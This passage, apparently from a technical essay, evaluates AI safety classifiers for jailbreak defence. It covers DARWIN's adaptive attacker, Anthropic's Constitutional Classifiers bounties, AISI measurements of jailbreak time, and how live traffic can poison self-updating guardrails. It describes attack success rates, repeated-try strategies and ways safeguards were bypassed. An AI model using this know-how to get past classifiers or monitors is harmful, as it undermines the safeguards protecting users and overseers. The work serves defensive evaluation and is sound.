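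Allowing 60 tries also makes success much more likely. If each try had an independent 3% chance of success, at least one of the 60 would succeed 84% of the time, because 1 − 0.97⁶⁰ is about 0.84. Real tries are neither independent nor equally likely to work, but a classifier that catches nearly every attempt can still fail to stop a persistent attacker.

For the same reason, high unsafe recall on a public test set may be weak evidence of resistance to adaptive attacks. Qwen3Guard flags 98.2% of HarmBench's prompts as written, yet DARWIN's attacker got 99.7% of the requests past it, after an average of 2.7 tries. The attacker had practised on this classifier, carrying over what it learned from one request to the next. DARWIN's final classifier flags 99.0% of the prompts as written, an improvement of only 0.8 points, but this test barely measures the weakness DARWIN was built to fix. *Evaluating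 the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) similarly criticises existing benchmarks for often emphasising obviously harmful requests.

A disguised prompt counts as a successful attack only if a judge decides that its harmful intent has survived. The researchers used GPT-4o as the judge, then had Gemini 3.1 Pro judge the same attacks on the original Qwen3Guard. The success rate changed only from 99.7% to 99.2%, so the choice of judge seems to matter little for those attacks, but the researchers didn't report this check for the matrix or the held-out families.

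The choice of attacker is a bigger concern, because training against one adaptive attacker evidently gives a model little protection against a different one. The researchers also ran their attacker against four language models that other teams had trained against adaptive attackers. It succeeded on 97% to 100% of requests against three models from Wen and colleagues, and on 92% against a model from another project.

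The same could be true of DARWIN's classifier. The paper tests six other attack methods on Qwen3Guard and on YuFeng-XGuard, another safety classifier, but reports no such test on its own classifier. Running those six attacks on it would be an easy way to check whether it also resists attacks from sources other than the attacker it trained with.

### Why harmless prompts need disguises too

Suppose a user asks for a story in which a retired gardener teaches his granddaughter to keep slugs off the lettuce. The request is harmless, but its fictional frame resembles a common kind of jailbreak. If every training prompt with such a frame is harmful, the classifier can score well by flagging the frame, regardless of what the user asks for.

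DARWIN disguises harmless prompts with the same strategies it uses for attacks and trains the classifier to let them through. The researchers measured the effect on PIQA, which contains questions about everyday physical tasks, and on JBB-Benign, a set of harmless prompts used to test for needless refusals.

| Training | Benign pass rate, PIQA | Benign pass rate, JBB-Benign |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 98.8% | 80.0% |
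| Without disguised harmless prompts | 81.5% | 59.0% |
| Without any harmless prompts | 58.2% | 25.0% |

Removing the disguised harmless prompts from the training data lowers the JBB-Benign score by 21 points, and removing the harmless originals as well lowers it by another 34. The share of harmful training texts may account for some of this. If nothing replaces the 225 disguised harmless prompts, that share rises from 10% to 18%, which could make the classifier more likely to flag any text. Training a version with extra undisguised harmless prompts in their place would separate this effect from the effect of losing the disguised examples.

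Unsafe recall went up in both reduced versions, although these classifiers are much worse to use. If the matched comparison had included them, a ranking by recall would have favoured them. The lack of benign pass rates in that comparison is therefore a serious gap.

Even the full method flags a fifth of the prompts in JBB-Benign, though YuFeng-XGuard flags 41%. On XSTest's harmless prompts, the full method passes 97.6% and YuFeng-XGuard passes 94.0%. The harmless training prompts came from OR-Bench, which was built to test for needless refusals, so some of this advantage may be due to the choice of data rather than the disguises.

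The paper also reports a benign pass rate of nearly 100% across six other sets, but these contain material such as school science questions and arithmetic problems. In the team's model card, ZJU-Safety's *DARWIN-Guard*, all seven classifiers average at least 98.9% on eleven sets of mostly similar material. Neither document reports the pass rate on disguised harmless prompts, which this part of the training was supposed to improve.

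### Nine benchmarks instead of twelve

An earlier version of the paper's abstract gave an average unsafe recall of 91.6% on twelve benchmarks, where the current one gives 95.0% on nine. The model card still shows the earlier results. Eight benchmarks appear in both versions, which makes it possible to work out where the change came from:

| Benchmarks | Qwen3Guard | DARWIN's classifier | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
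| Earlier twelve | 85.9% | 91.6% | 5.7 points |
| Shared eight, earlier results | 88.8% | 93.7% | 4.9 points |
| Shared eight, current results | 88.8% | 95.6% | 6.8 points |
| Current nine | 84.7% | 95.0% | 10.3 points |

The researchers removed four benchmarks, including the two on which their classifier scored lowest (75.6% and 82.8%). They may have had a good reason to remove at least one, BeaverTails, because they use prompts from a related BeaverTails collection to decide which strategies enter the pool.

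The classifier's results also changed between versions. Its recall on JailbreakHub, a collection of jailbreaks, rose from 83.2% to 95.2%, but it fell slightly on two of the eight shared benchmarks. The other classifiers' scores on those eight are identical in both versions, so the team probably retrained its classifier or changed how it was run. Anyone who downloads the model should check which set of results it reproduces.

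S-Eval, the one added benchmark, contributes most to the gain over Qwen3Guard. Recall on it rose from 52.0% to 90.0%, which accounts for 4.2 of the 10.3 points. DARWIN's classifier has the highest average in both versions, so its lead over other classifiers doesn't depend on the selection of benchmarks, but the size of its improvement does. The gaps between training methods may also depend on the selection, but the paper gives only an average for each of the other methods, so this can't be checked. If static training did poorly mainly on S-Eval, its 5.4-point deficit would reflect that benchmark more than a general weakness of fixed attacks.

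### Similar comparisons by other teams

No outside team appears to have published a test of DARWIN's classifier or repeated its matched comparison. The closest evidence comes from related tasks.

Man, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *FORK*, built a guardrail at Amazon Web Services for AI agents, which are language models that can take actions such as making payments. Before the agent carries out an action, a language model checks it using a library of written rules. Co-evolution changes these rules but not the model's weights. The researchers compared several versions of the guardrail by how often attacks succeeded and how many of the user's legitimate tasks the agent completed during an attack.

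| Version | Attack success rate | Legitimate tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Full co-evolution | 31.1% | 68.4% |
| Attacker never evolves | 35.8% | 64.2% |
| Each side trains only against the latest opponent | 36.2% | 67.5% |
| No learned rules, same message for every refusal | 30.3% | 58.6% |

An evolving attacker improved two measures, both by less than 5 points, and each trained version was trained only once. Compared with the guardrail without learned rules, co-evolution mostly made the agent more useful. The agent completed nearly 10 points more of its legitimate tasks, while the guardrail was about as hard to attack. Similarly, in Wen and colleagues' comparison, training against a learning attacker reduced needless refusals but not attack success. A builder who measures only resistance to attack could therefore miss much of the benefit.

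Results from the version trained only against the latest opponent suggest that old attackers are worth keeping. Man and colleagues ran saved attackers against saved guardrails on their training tasks. Each new attacker did better against the current guardrail, but no single attacker was best against every guardrail. DARWIN keeps its old strategies in the pool, which probably serves the same purpose as keeping old attackers.

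Two other projects report results in favour of co-evolution. In *AEGIS* (2025), a detector for prompt injection (instructions hidden in material that a language model reads) caught fewer attacks overall when it trained on a static set, because it failed to generalise to new ones. *GPT-Red* (2026) trains an attacking model together with a varied set of defending models, and reports that attackers trained against fixed defenders did well against those defenders but worse against others. If the same holds for safety classifiers, a generator trained against one frozen classifier would be a poor source of attacks for the next one.

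But an attacker that faces a learning defender doesn't necessarily produce varied attacks. *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) measured the share of an attacker's training prompts that began with common openings. Late in training, it was 83% to 88% when the defender learned too, and 80% to 92% when the defender was frozen. These results come from a single run with small defender updates, so more extensive training might give a different result. DARWIN's entry test keeps near-duplicate strategies out of the pool, but the generator could still rely on a few of the 200. A builder running this comparison should count how often each strategy appears in the training texts, since 500 new prompts that use the same few disguises may be less useful than a varied fixed set.

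## Testing a frozen classifier before release

Comparing training methods helps a developer decide how to build a classifier. Before releasing one, the developer has to test the exact version that users will meet. The test has five steps:

1. Fix the classifier's weights, its threshold and the action attached to a flag.
2. Run attacks from families and dates that the training data did not cover.
3. Run ordinary traffic and count the flags.
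4. Let attackers work against the fixed version and change their approach as they learn what it blocks.
5. Report the results with the number of tries, and with the time and help the attackers had.

If the classifier misses too many attacks in step 4 and the developer lowers the threshold, the false-alarm count from step 3 no longer applies, and the test has to start again.

### Fixing the version and the threshold

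The developer should choose the threshold on validation data before running the test. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's safeguards for its Claude language models, which use one classifier for prompts and another for replies. The researchers tried many pairs of thresholds and kept the pair that caught the most jailbreaks within set limits on false alarms. One limit was 5% of single-turn queries from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. However, they seem to have chosen the thresholds using the same jailbreaks on which they report results, so the results probably slightly overstate how well the classifiers perform.

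The rest of the system has to be frozen along with the classifier. When people attacked an early version of the system, one reported attack seemed to defeat it completely. The cause was a programming error that let up to 128 more tokens reach the user after the classifier had flagged the reply. Testing the classifier alone would have missed this error.

### Keeping some attacks out of training

The test attacks should include whole families that the classifier never trained on. DARWIN's final classifier still missed 26% of attacks in such a test. Sharma and colleagues held back 5,681 jailbreak attempts built from techniques that they hadn't used to vary the training data. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), who describe the successor system in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, separated attacks by person instead. For one set of tests, they used about 7,000 exchanges from attackers whose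 work had never entered the training data.

Splitting the training and test data by date comes closest to conditions after release, when a frozen classifier faces attacks that people invented after its training ended. For example, the developer could end the training data on 1 March and test only on attacks first seen later. But old attacks often come back with new wording, so an attack first seen after the cutoff may not be a new kind of attack. It is best to hold back whole families of attacks from training as well as splitting by date.

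### Ordinary traffic

In use, harmful requests can be far rarer than even the 1% considered earlier, which lowers precision further. Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful, and a classifier has an unsafe recall of 95% and flags 0.5% of harmless requests. In a million requests, 100 are harmful and 999,900 are harmless. The classifier flags 95 of the harmful ones and about 5,000 of the harmless ones, so its precision is

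$$\frac{95}{95+5{,}000}\approx 1.9\%$$

If the guardrail refuses flagged requests, it needlessly refuses about 5,000 people to stop 95 harmful requests. If it sends flagged requests to human reviewers, they read about 54 texts for each harmful one. Perfect recall would barely help, because it would add only five correct flags. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.05% would raise precision to about 16%.

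A developer can measure the flag rate in a shadow deployment, where the classifier runs on live traffic but doesn't act on its flags. The traffic is unlabelled, but when harmful requests are this rare, most flags are false alarms, so the flag rate is a good estimate of the false positive rate. It is almost no use for estimating recall. A sample of 5,000 requests would contain an average of only 0.5 harmful requests.

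### Adaptive attackers and the number of tries

Cunningham and colleagues note that attackers typically develop new attacks to get around defences that used to work. Testing the frozen classifier therefore requires people or programs that can see its responses and try again.

If an attack has a probability *p* of success on each try, and the tries are independent, the chance of seeing no success in 300 tries is $(1-p)^{300}$. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.0099. So after 300 failures, the tester can put a 95% upper bound of about 1% on the success rate. (Dividing 3 by the number of failed tries gives nearly the same answer.)

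If the true rate is 1%, the chance of at least one success in 200 independent tries is

$$1-0.99^{200}\approx 87\%$$

A classifier that blocked all 300 test attacks could therefore still have a weakness that an attacker with 200 tries would exploit seven times out of eight. To bring the upper bound on that chance down to 5%, the tester would need to run about 11,700 attacks without a success.

Both calculations apply only to the kind of attack tested. Three hundred prompts with the same disguise give no bound on the success rate of a different disguise, and they may amount to far fewer than 300 independent tries. Adaptive attackers' tries aren't independent either, so reporting who the attackers were, how long they worked and how far they got is more useful than giving a bound.

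### The first Constitutional Classifiers

Sharma and colleagues started from a "constitution", a list of rules about what to allow and what to restrict. It allows explaining high-school chemistry, for example, but not helping someone acquire restricted chemicals. A language model without refusal training wrote prompts and replies for each category. The researchers then produced more examples by translating these, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks.

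The researchers also had a language model, prompted with earlier successful attacks as examples, invent new attacks for training the version that people attacked. Some of these attacks appeared to work but didn't get an answer to the original harmful question, and training on them made the classifier worse, much as label drift does. After filtering, the attacks and a similar number of harmless questions about dangerous topics generally made up less than 2% of the training data.

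The generator and the classifier did not co-evolve. The data came from a largely fixed procedure, and the researchers added the generator's attacks as one-off datasets without ever training it against the classifier. When they noticed weaknesses, they revised the rules and retrained, but they did this by hand. The test results are therefore evidence about careful synthetic data and how to test a classifier, and they don't show whether co-evolution would have done better.

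The paper's best-known results belong to two different versions:

| | Prototype | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Harm covered | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Chemical weapons |
| Attackers | 183 active participants | Automated attacks |
| Main result | No universal jailbreak | Over 95% of attacks blocked, against 14% without classifiers |
| Refusals | About 44% of ordinary traffic | 0.38 percentage points more than without classifiers |
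| Extra computation | High | 23.7% |

A universal jailbreak is a single strategy that gets detailed harmful answers to the great majority of questions in a field. Sharma and colleagues focus on them because a complicated weapons project needs many correct answers, and a novice can't easily tell which answers are wrong.

Anthropic invited 405 people to look for one in the prototype and offered up to $15,000 for each report. The participants knew how the system was built and had to get answers to ten forbidden questions. A language model with a checklist judged each answer, which passed if it had at least half the detail of a typical answer from an unguarded model. For most of the programme, participants could resubmit once after learning which of their answers had passed. The researchers estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours in total, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417.

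None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions, though nine answered more than six. When answers had to be as detailed as an unguarded answer, no report answered more than five. Sharma and colleagues think many high-scoring answers exploited the checklist and were less useful than their scores imply.

This result is impressive, but the system refused 44% of ordinary traffic, which was too much for release. The later version was far more usable, but the paper reports only automated attacks on it. It raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, which was not a statistically significant increase.

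The average also doesn't show that a chemistry student would get these refusals much more often than most users. The later version flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general knowledge test, and 26% of those in GPQA, a much harder science test. In real chemistry conversations from WildChat, it blocked 3.4%, in addition to the 3.6% that the language model itself refused.

### A week of public attacks

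In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to try to make a guarded model answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Its web page *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 people got past at least one question. They spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats.

Nobody got past all eight questions in the first five days. Four participants did so on the sixth and seventh days, one with a universal jailbreak and another with one that Anthropic considered borderline universal. A five-day test would have missed these successes. Anthropic had also announced cash prizes on the third day, so both the prizes and the extra time may have contributed.

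The participants learned from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, while someone trying to make a weapon would have to find out by following the instructions. Providing a grader is sensible in a release test because it reveals weaknesses sooner, but it makes the hours the participants took a poor estimate of the hours a real attacker would need.

### The successor

Further tests showed that attackers could exploit the fact that the two classifiers worked separately, since a harmful reply can look harmless without its prompt. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the pair with an "exchange" classifier, which judges the reply in the context of the prompt. This worked better but cost 50% more to run. They then put a smaller classifier in front of it, so that the larger one runs only on exchanges the smaller one finds suspicious.

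The final version uses a linear probe for this first stage. The probe estimates whether an exchange is harmful by taking a weighted sum of activations, which are numbers the language model computes as it writes. Because the model already computes them, the probe adds almost no computation. In a month of shadow deployment on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier, and the system combined the two scores for those exchanges.

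The successor was still trained on data from Sharma and colleagues' procedure, so it isn't a case of co-evolution either. Cunningham and colleagues list automated attacks as a possible way to improve the data in future.

People tried to attack four systems. A "high-risk vulnerability" is an attack that gets a system to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions, with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

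| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attack queries | Vulnerabilities per 100,000 queries | Refusals on live traffic | Computation (first system = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 1.9 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.9 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two stages | 5 | 569,000 | 0.9 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Two stages with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.5 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

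Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system. They found one vulnerability, which took 30 hours, but no attack got answers to all eight questions at the required level of detail. Four attacks did so against the separate classifiers, after an average of 27 hours, and one did so against the exchange classifier, after 100 hours.

The final system has the lowest rate, but attackers found only one vulnerability in it, which is too few to establish an improvement. If it were as weak per query as the oldest system, the separate classifiers, attackers would find an average of 3.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries, and would still have about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The three newer systems together had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the oldest, which is better evidence of progress.

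Cunningham and colleagues also changed the conditions for the last two systems. They replaced four of the eight questions, showed attackers the old questions with their grading checklists, and raised the top reward to $35,000. All of this should have made weaknesses easier to find. But they also stopped charging queries against a limited credit, which may have encouraged careless attempts and so lowered the number of vulnerabilities found per query.

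According to a footnote in the paper, expert attackers working outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the earlier two-stage system, although they needed substantial effort and automated tools. Bounty participants had sent that system 569,000 queries without finding one. The paper reports no universal jailbreaks for the final system, but it doesn't report a comparable expert attack either, so this result comes from the same kind of test that missed them in the two-stage system.

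The savings in computation are large and easier to trust. The final classifiers need about a fortieth of the computation of the exchange classifier. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that they add about 1% to the computation for Claude Opus 4.0 traffic. The 3.5 in the table is relative to the older classifiers, so it doesn't conflict with the 1% figure.

The 87% fall in refusals reported in the same summary, from 0.38% to 0.05%, is measured against the result from the 2025 paper. The fall is about a third, from 0.073% to 0.050%, when measured against the separate classifiers that the team rebuilt for this study. Both intermediate systems refused less than the final one. The rebuilt separate classifiers and the exchange classifier had thresholds set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, but one refused nearly twice as much live traffic as the other. A developer therefore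 can't rely on a public collection such as WildChat to predict refusals on its own service.

### How long experts need

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading AI systems, measures safeguards by how long experts take to defeat them. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, compares two systems released six months apart. The institute's experts needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the first system and over 7 hours in the second, about 40 times as long. They could use a publicly known weakness against the first system but had to develop a new attack for the second.

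The institute links this progress to extra layers of protection, including Constitutional Classifiers, but it found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. The time for each system comes from one expert team, and a different team might have been much faster or slower.

Strong protection in one subject is weak evidence of protection in another. In a talk, *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies of the institute said that one model took about 5 hours to jailbreak for a narrow set of biological requests and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Developers have often built extra classifiers only for the most dangerous subjects, so the results of a release test should list the subjects tested.

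More capable models aren't reliably better at resisting attacks. In data from a public attack competition, the UK AI Security Institute found that scores on the GPQA benchmark explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance to attack. The institute attributes the differences mainly to how much effort and money developers put into their safeguards. Developers therefore still need to run the test when the protected model becomes more capable.

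### What a passed test supports

In Cunningham and colleagues' test, bounty participants attacked one version for about 1,736 hours and found one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak. The result helps in deciding whether to release that version, but it doesn't show that no universal jailbreak exists.

The test result doesn't automatically apply to another version of the classifier. Sharma and colleagues replayed a sample of the prompts from the first bounty against improved classifiers, and fewer got through than with the original ones. But the attackers had designed those prompts for the original classifiers, and nobody had tried to find the new ones' weaknesses. The researchers warn that the results may not be representative. When a system uses a linear probe, the result also depends on the language model whose activations the probe reads. If Anthropic replaced Claude Sonnet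 4.5 with another model, the activations would change, and the combined system would need a new test even if the second-stage classifier stayed the same.

The threshold matters just as much. The prototype blocked universal jailbreaks but also refused 44% of ordinary traffic. Raising its threshold enough to make it usable for most people would also let more attacks through, and the bounty did not measure how many.

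Passing the test also becomes less informative over time. Finding a new attack may take an expert seven hours, but once someone publishes it, others can copy it in minutes, as the institute's experts did with the first system. A frozen classifier stays vulnerable to that attack until the developer releases a new version. Anthropic left the classifiers in its public demo unchanged so that people could attack a fixed target. It pointed out that in ordinary use it could investigate users who repeatedly trigger the classifiers, and update the classifiers when it finds a weakness.

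## Deciding what may change after release

Before release, a developer has to decide whether the classifier may change once it is in use, which parts may change, and who must approve the changes. Calling the classifier "adaptive" doesn't answer these questions, because the word can describe a classifier that adapted to attacks only during training or one that keeps changing after release.

### The update equations

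Let *C* stand for everything that determines the classifier's answers: its weights, threshold, rules and memory (stored examples that it consults). In training-time adaptivity, *C* changes in response to attacks for a fixed number of rounds, *R*, and then stops:

$$C_{t+1}=\text{Train}(C_t,\,A_t)\quad\text{for } t=0,\dots,R-1,\qquad C_{\text{live}}=C_R$$

Here $A_t$ is the set of labelled texts that the generator produced against $C_t$. The classifier remains $C_R$ after release, however many texts users send. In CHILLGuard, a simple case, Yu and colleagues trained three classifiers in succession, and the third is the finished one.

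In deployment-time adaptivity, a rule *F* keeps changing the classifier as live texts arrive:

$$C_{n+1}=F(C_n,\,x_n,\,z_n)\quad\text{for } n=1,2,3,\dots$$

The live text is $x_n$, and $z_n$ is any information the system later obtains about it, such as a user's complaint or the verdict of a second check. There is no final value. *AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) uses a rule of this kind. It measures how far each prompt lies from the classifier's training data, updates a small part of the weights if that distance exceeds a set threshold, and otherwise leaves the classifier unchanged.

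A release update lies between the two. The developer trains a candidate, $\hat C$, offline, tests it and then decides:

$$C^{(k+1)}=\begin{cases}\hat C & \text{if the developer approves it}\\ C^{(k)} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The candidate may have trained on attacks from live traffic, so users can influence the next version, but only through a candidate that someone can test and reject. With deployment-time adaptivity, the developer approves the rule *F* and a starting classifier before seeing most of the data that *F* will use.

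### What "online" means

*DARWIN* describes its method as online adversarial training and criticises other guardrails because they "remain static after deployment". A reader could easily conclude that DARWIN's classifier learns from its users. The paper's update equations show that it doesn't. In each round, the classifier's weights change as follows:

$$\theta_{t+1}=\arg\min_\theta\;\mathcal{L}\big(\theta;\;\text{Attack}(\mathcal{A}_{t+1},\,G_{\theta_t})\big)$$

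The term $\text{Attack}(\mathcal{A}_{t+1}, G_{\theta_t})$ is the batch of texts that the updated attacker, $\mathcal{A}_{t+1}$, generates against the current classifier, $G_{\theta_t}$. The equation includes no user text. The training is "online" only in the sense that each round uses new attacks generated against the classifier's current weights.

After the last round, the trained classifier is a file anyone can download. ZJU-Safety's model card calls the attacker an "online adversarial data generator", which is accurate but could cause the same misunderstanding. Until the team publishes another file, the classifier is as static after deployment as the guardrails the paper criticises.

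In learning theory, "online" means that a learner receives cases one at a time and must answer each before seeing the correct label. Engineers also call a system online when it handles live traffic. Because the term is ambiguous, anyone choosing a guardrail should ask directly whether a user's text can ever change the classifier.

### Four questions

Four questions are enough to tell most systems apart:

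1. What changes: the weights, the threshold, the rules, the memory or the written policy that the classifier applies?
2. Which data cause the change?
3. When does the change take effect?
4. Who approves it?

| System | What changes | Data | When | Who approves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Downloaded checkpoint | Nothing, until the operator installs another version | None from live traffic | At installation | The operator |
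| Quarterly retrain | Weights, and usually the threshold | New attacks from the past quarter, plus older training data | On release day | Whoever signs off the release tests |
| Daily blocklist | Rules | Attacks that got through the day before | The next morning | An analyst, or nobody if a program compiles the list |
| Self-updating memory | Stored examples | Live prompts that a later check caught | At the next memory update | Nobody |

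Even a downloaded checkpoint stays frozen only if the operator keeps it that way, because a program that fetches a model by name may load the publisher's latest version. The sample code in ZJU-Safety's model card also loads the classifier from two different repositories. An operator should therefore record the exact version and keep a copy.

Looking only at the weights isn't enough, because the blocklist can also change what the system refuses. Suppose an analyst adds a rule that blocks any prompt containing "poisonous" and "dog". An owner who asks which foods are poisonous to dogs now gets a refusal, although the classifier's weights haven't changed. If the analyst read the missed attacks and tested the rule, this is a release update on a daily schedule. If a program extracts phrases from user reports and blocks them automatically, this is deployment-time adaptivity, even though both systems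 produce a list of phrases once a day.

*GuardrailAgent* (2026) describes a system with a self-updating memory. One part of the system checks prompts and another checks responses, and both can consult stored examples. When the prompt check misses a jailbreak that the response check then catches, the system stores the prompt as a candidate for its prompt memory. It also searches periodically for new research on jailbreaks. No human intervenes in these updates, so a prompt that passed the first check may fail it days later, even though no model's weights have changed.

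What an update changes also affects which attacks it can stop. In *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that accumulated rules won't match an attack in a new form, and that a memory can't contain attacks the system hasn't yet encountered and handles variants poorly. They were arguing for their own system, which retrains the weights, but the weaknesses are plausible.

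For a linear probe, the first question must also cover the language model. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) studies a probe that stayed fixed, along with its threshold, while the language model underneath received updates. After such updates, the old threshold can stop working as intended. The operator could refit it to live traffic, but then the threshold is no longer frozen, and the people who send the traffic control some of the data that sets it.

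### Labels and evidence after release

During training, the developer can check the labels before the classifier learns from them, and a week's delay does no harm to users. *Operating-Point Failure* assumes that after release an operator "sees unlabelled traffic and gets no new labels", which is realistic for most services.

The labels that do arrive are a biased sample. Someone whose harmless question was refused may complain, but someone whose jailbreak worked has reason to keep quiet, so a classifier that learned only from complaints would gradually let more prompts through. GuardrailAgent records a missed prompt only when its response check catches the result, so jailbreaks that get past both the prompt and response checks never enter its memory this way. AdaptiveGuard treats unfamiliarity as the sign of an attack, but a harmless prompt written in an unusual dialect may look unfamiliar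 too.

The one great advantage of live traffic is that it contains the attacks people really use, which a generator can only approximate. Release updates can use the same attacks after people have checked the labels, but the correction reaches users later.

Continued learning also limits how long test results apply. The results for $C_R$ cover every answer it gives until the next release, provided the rest of the system stays the same, but those for a starting classifier stop applying once *F* has changed it enough. A developer can test *F* itself by feeding it simulated traffic, but different traffic leads to different classifiers, and nobody can test every possible sequence of traffic. Investigating a single error also takes more work, since finding out why the gardener got a refusal on Tuesday requires a copy of the classifier as it was at that time.

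### Who moves first

A developer who releases a frozen classifier is like the leader in a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a move, and a follower sees it and responds. *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (2017) applies this model to classifiers, with the developer as leader and the people being classified as followers who alter their data in response. Attackers can respond without seeing the weights by sending prompts, noting which get through, and relying on what they have learned until the next release. The developer should therefore choose a classifier by how well it performs after attackers have responded, which a release test with adaptive attackers is meant to measure.

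Updating the classifier more often can reverse which side leads and which follows. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar et al., 2021) shows that the order depends on which side adapts faster. If a spam filter stays in place for months, spammers do best by tailoring their emails to it. If the filter instead retrains every few hours and spammers change their emails once a week, a new email spends almost the whole week facing filters that have already learned from it. The spammers then become the leaders and do best by predicting how the filter will react.

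Under the paper's assumptions, play converges to the equilibrium in which the slower side leads. When the classifier is a logistic regression, both sides prefer the equilibrium in which the people being classified lead. This is an argument for fast updates, but it holds only if the developer sees labelled data and adapts much faster than the attackers.

A safety classifier rarely has that advantage. An attacker can reword a prompt in seconds, and DARWIN's attacker needed fewer than three tries on average to get past Qwen3Guard. Retraining every night is too slow against someone who tries twenty prompts in an evening, but it may be fast enough against people who copy a published jailbreak and don't know how to alter it.

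Most attackers fall somewhere between these two. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) considers people who learn from repeated attempts instead of finding the best response at once, for example by favouring whatever has worked best so far. Attackers can share a record of what has worked, and it stays accurate while the classifier is frozen but becomes less reliable if the classifier changes often.

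Reacting quickly also carries a risk, because people can manipulate the reaction. Zrnic and colleagues cite ride-sharing drivers who logged off together, waited for the shortage to raise fares, and then logged back on. An attacker who knows that a classifier learns from traffic can likewise send texts to influence the next version.

### What a regret bound guarantees

A learner that keeps updating can have a mathematical guarantee of a kind that a frozen classifier lacks. The guarantee concerns regret, the number of mistakes it makes beyond those of the best single candidate on the same cases. The Hedge algorithm keeps a weight for each of *K* candidate classifiers and picks one at random to answer each case, with probability proportional to its weight. It then learns the correct label and reduces the weight of every candidate that was wrong. *Modifying Squint for Prediction with Expert Advice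 in a Changing Environment* (2022) gives the rule, which for equal starting weights is

$$w_k\;\propto\;e^{-\eta L_k}$$

where $L_k$ is the number of mistakes candidate *k* has made so far and η sets how quickly the weights change. After *T* cases, the expected regret is at most

$$\frac{\ln K}{\eta}+\frac{\eta T}{8}$$

A small η makes Hedge slow to abandon bad candidates, which increases the first term, while a large one makes it overreact to single mistakes, which increases the second. *Follow the Leader If You Can, Hedge If You Must* (2013) shows that the best choice is $\eta=\sqrt{8\ln K/T}$, which makes the terms equal. For 1,000 candidates and 10,000 cases, η is about 0.074, so each mistake costs a candidate about 7% of its weight. The bound becomes

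$$\sqrt{\frac{T\ln K}{2}}=\sqrt{\frac{10{,}000\times 6.91}{2}}\approx 186$$

If the best candidate makes 300 mistakes, Hedge's expected total is at most about 486, or 186 more. (A simpler proof in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) gives a looser bound of 372 extra mistakes.) The average extra error is below 2% per case, and it shrinks with more cases because the bound grows only with the square root of *T*.

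The guarantee holds for any sequence of cases, including one that an attacker chooses. According to *On the optimality of the Hedge algorithm in the stochastic regime* (2018), no algorithm can improve on the rate at which this worst-case bound grows. A developer who doesn't know the number of cases in advance can use a version whose η shrinks over time, which has a bound of about 263.

The choice must be random because, as Mohri notes in *Advanced Machine Learning*, no deterministic algorithm can keep its regret growing more slowly than the number of cases when every answer is either right or wrong. An opponent who can predict the algorithm's answers can make all of them wrong, while one of two candidates that always disagree will be right at least half the time.

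The assumptions behind the formula are hard to satisfy. Above all, Hedge needs the true label after every case, including the cases it let through. A person labelling 100 prompts an afternoon would need 100 afternoons to label 10,000, and the proof requires each label to arrive before the next prompt. Hedge also has to score all the candidates on every case. Using ten classifiers at 100 thresholds each would keep the computation manageable, but Hedge can't add new candidates. If all 1,000 miss a new attack, Hedge misses it too and still has zero regret on that attack.

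A bound of 186 extra mistakes is also useless as a safety guarantee when harm is rare. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, a candidate that passes everything makes about one mistake in 10,000 cases. Counting a false alarm as a thousandth of a miss doesn't help, because the bound would still allow the equivalent of 186 extra misses when only one request was harmful.

### Low regret with the wrong classifier

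Even with perfect labels, a developer can't use the bound on Hedge's regret to judge how well a frozen classifier would do once attackers adapt to it. Hedge's regret compares candidates on the texts that attackers sent, but attackers would have sent different texts to a different classifier. Stackelberg regret accounts for this by comparing the learner with the best fixed classifier after attackers have responded to that classifier.

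Chen, Liu and Podimata (2019), in *Learning Strategy-Aware Linear Classifiers*, constructed a case in which the two measures conflict. It has two classifiers, called P and Q here, with these expected error rates:

| Classifier | People adapt to P | People adapt to Q |
|---|---|---|
| P | 20% | 90% |
| Q | 5% | 25% |

Suppose a developer uses P for 10,000 cases and it makes about 2,000 mistakes. Q would have made only 500 on the same texts, so the ordinary regret is 1,500, and a learner that minimises this regret switches to Q. People then adapt to Q, which makes 2,500 mistakes in the next 10,000 cases. P would have made 9,000 on those texts, so the learner does not switch back. Its ordinary regret on these cases is zero, but it makes 500 more mistakes than if it had stayed with P.

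A developer makes the same mistake by testing a replacement for P on a replay of last quarter's attacks. The replay gives the 5% in the left-hand column, and the 25% appears only after attackers have adapted to Q.

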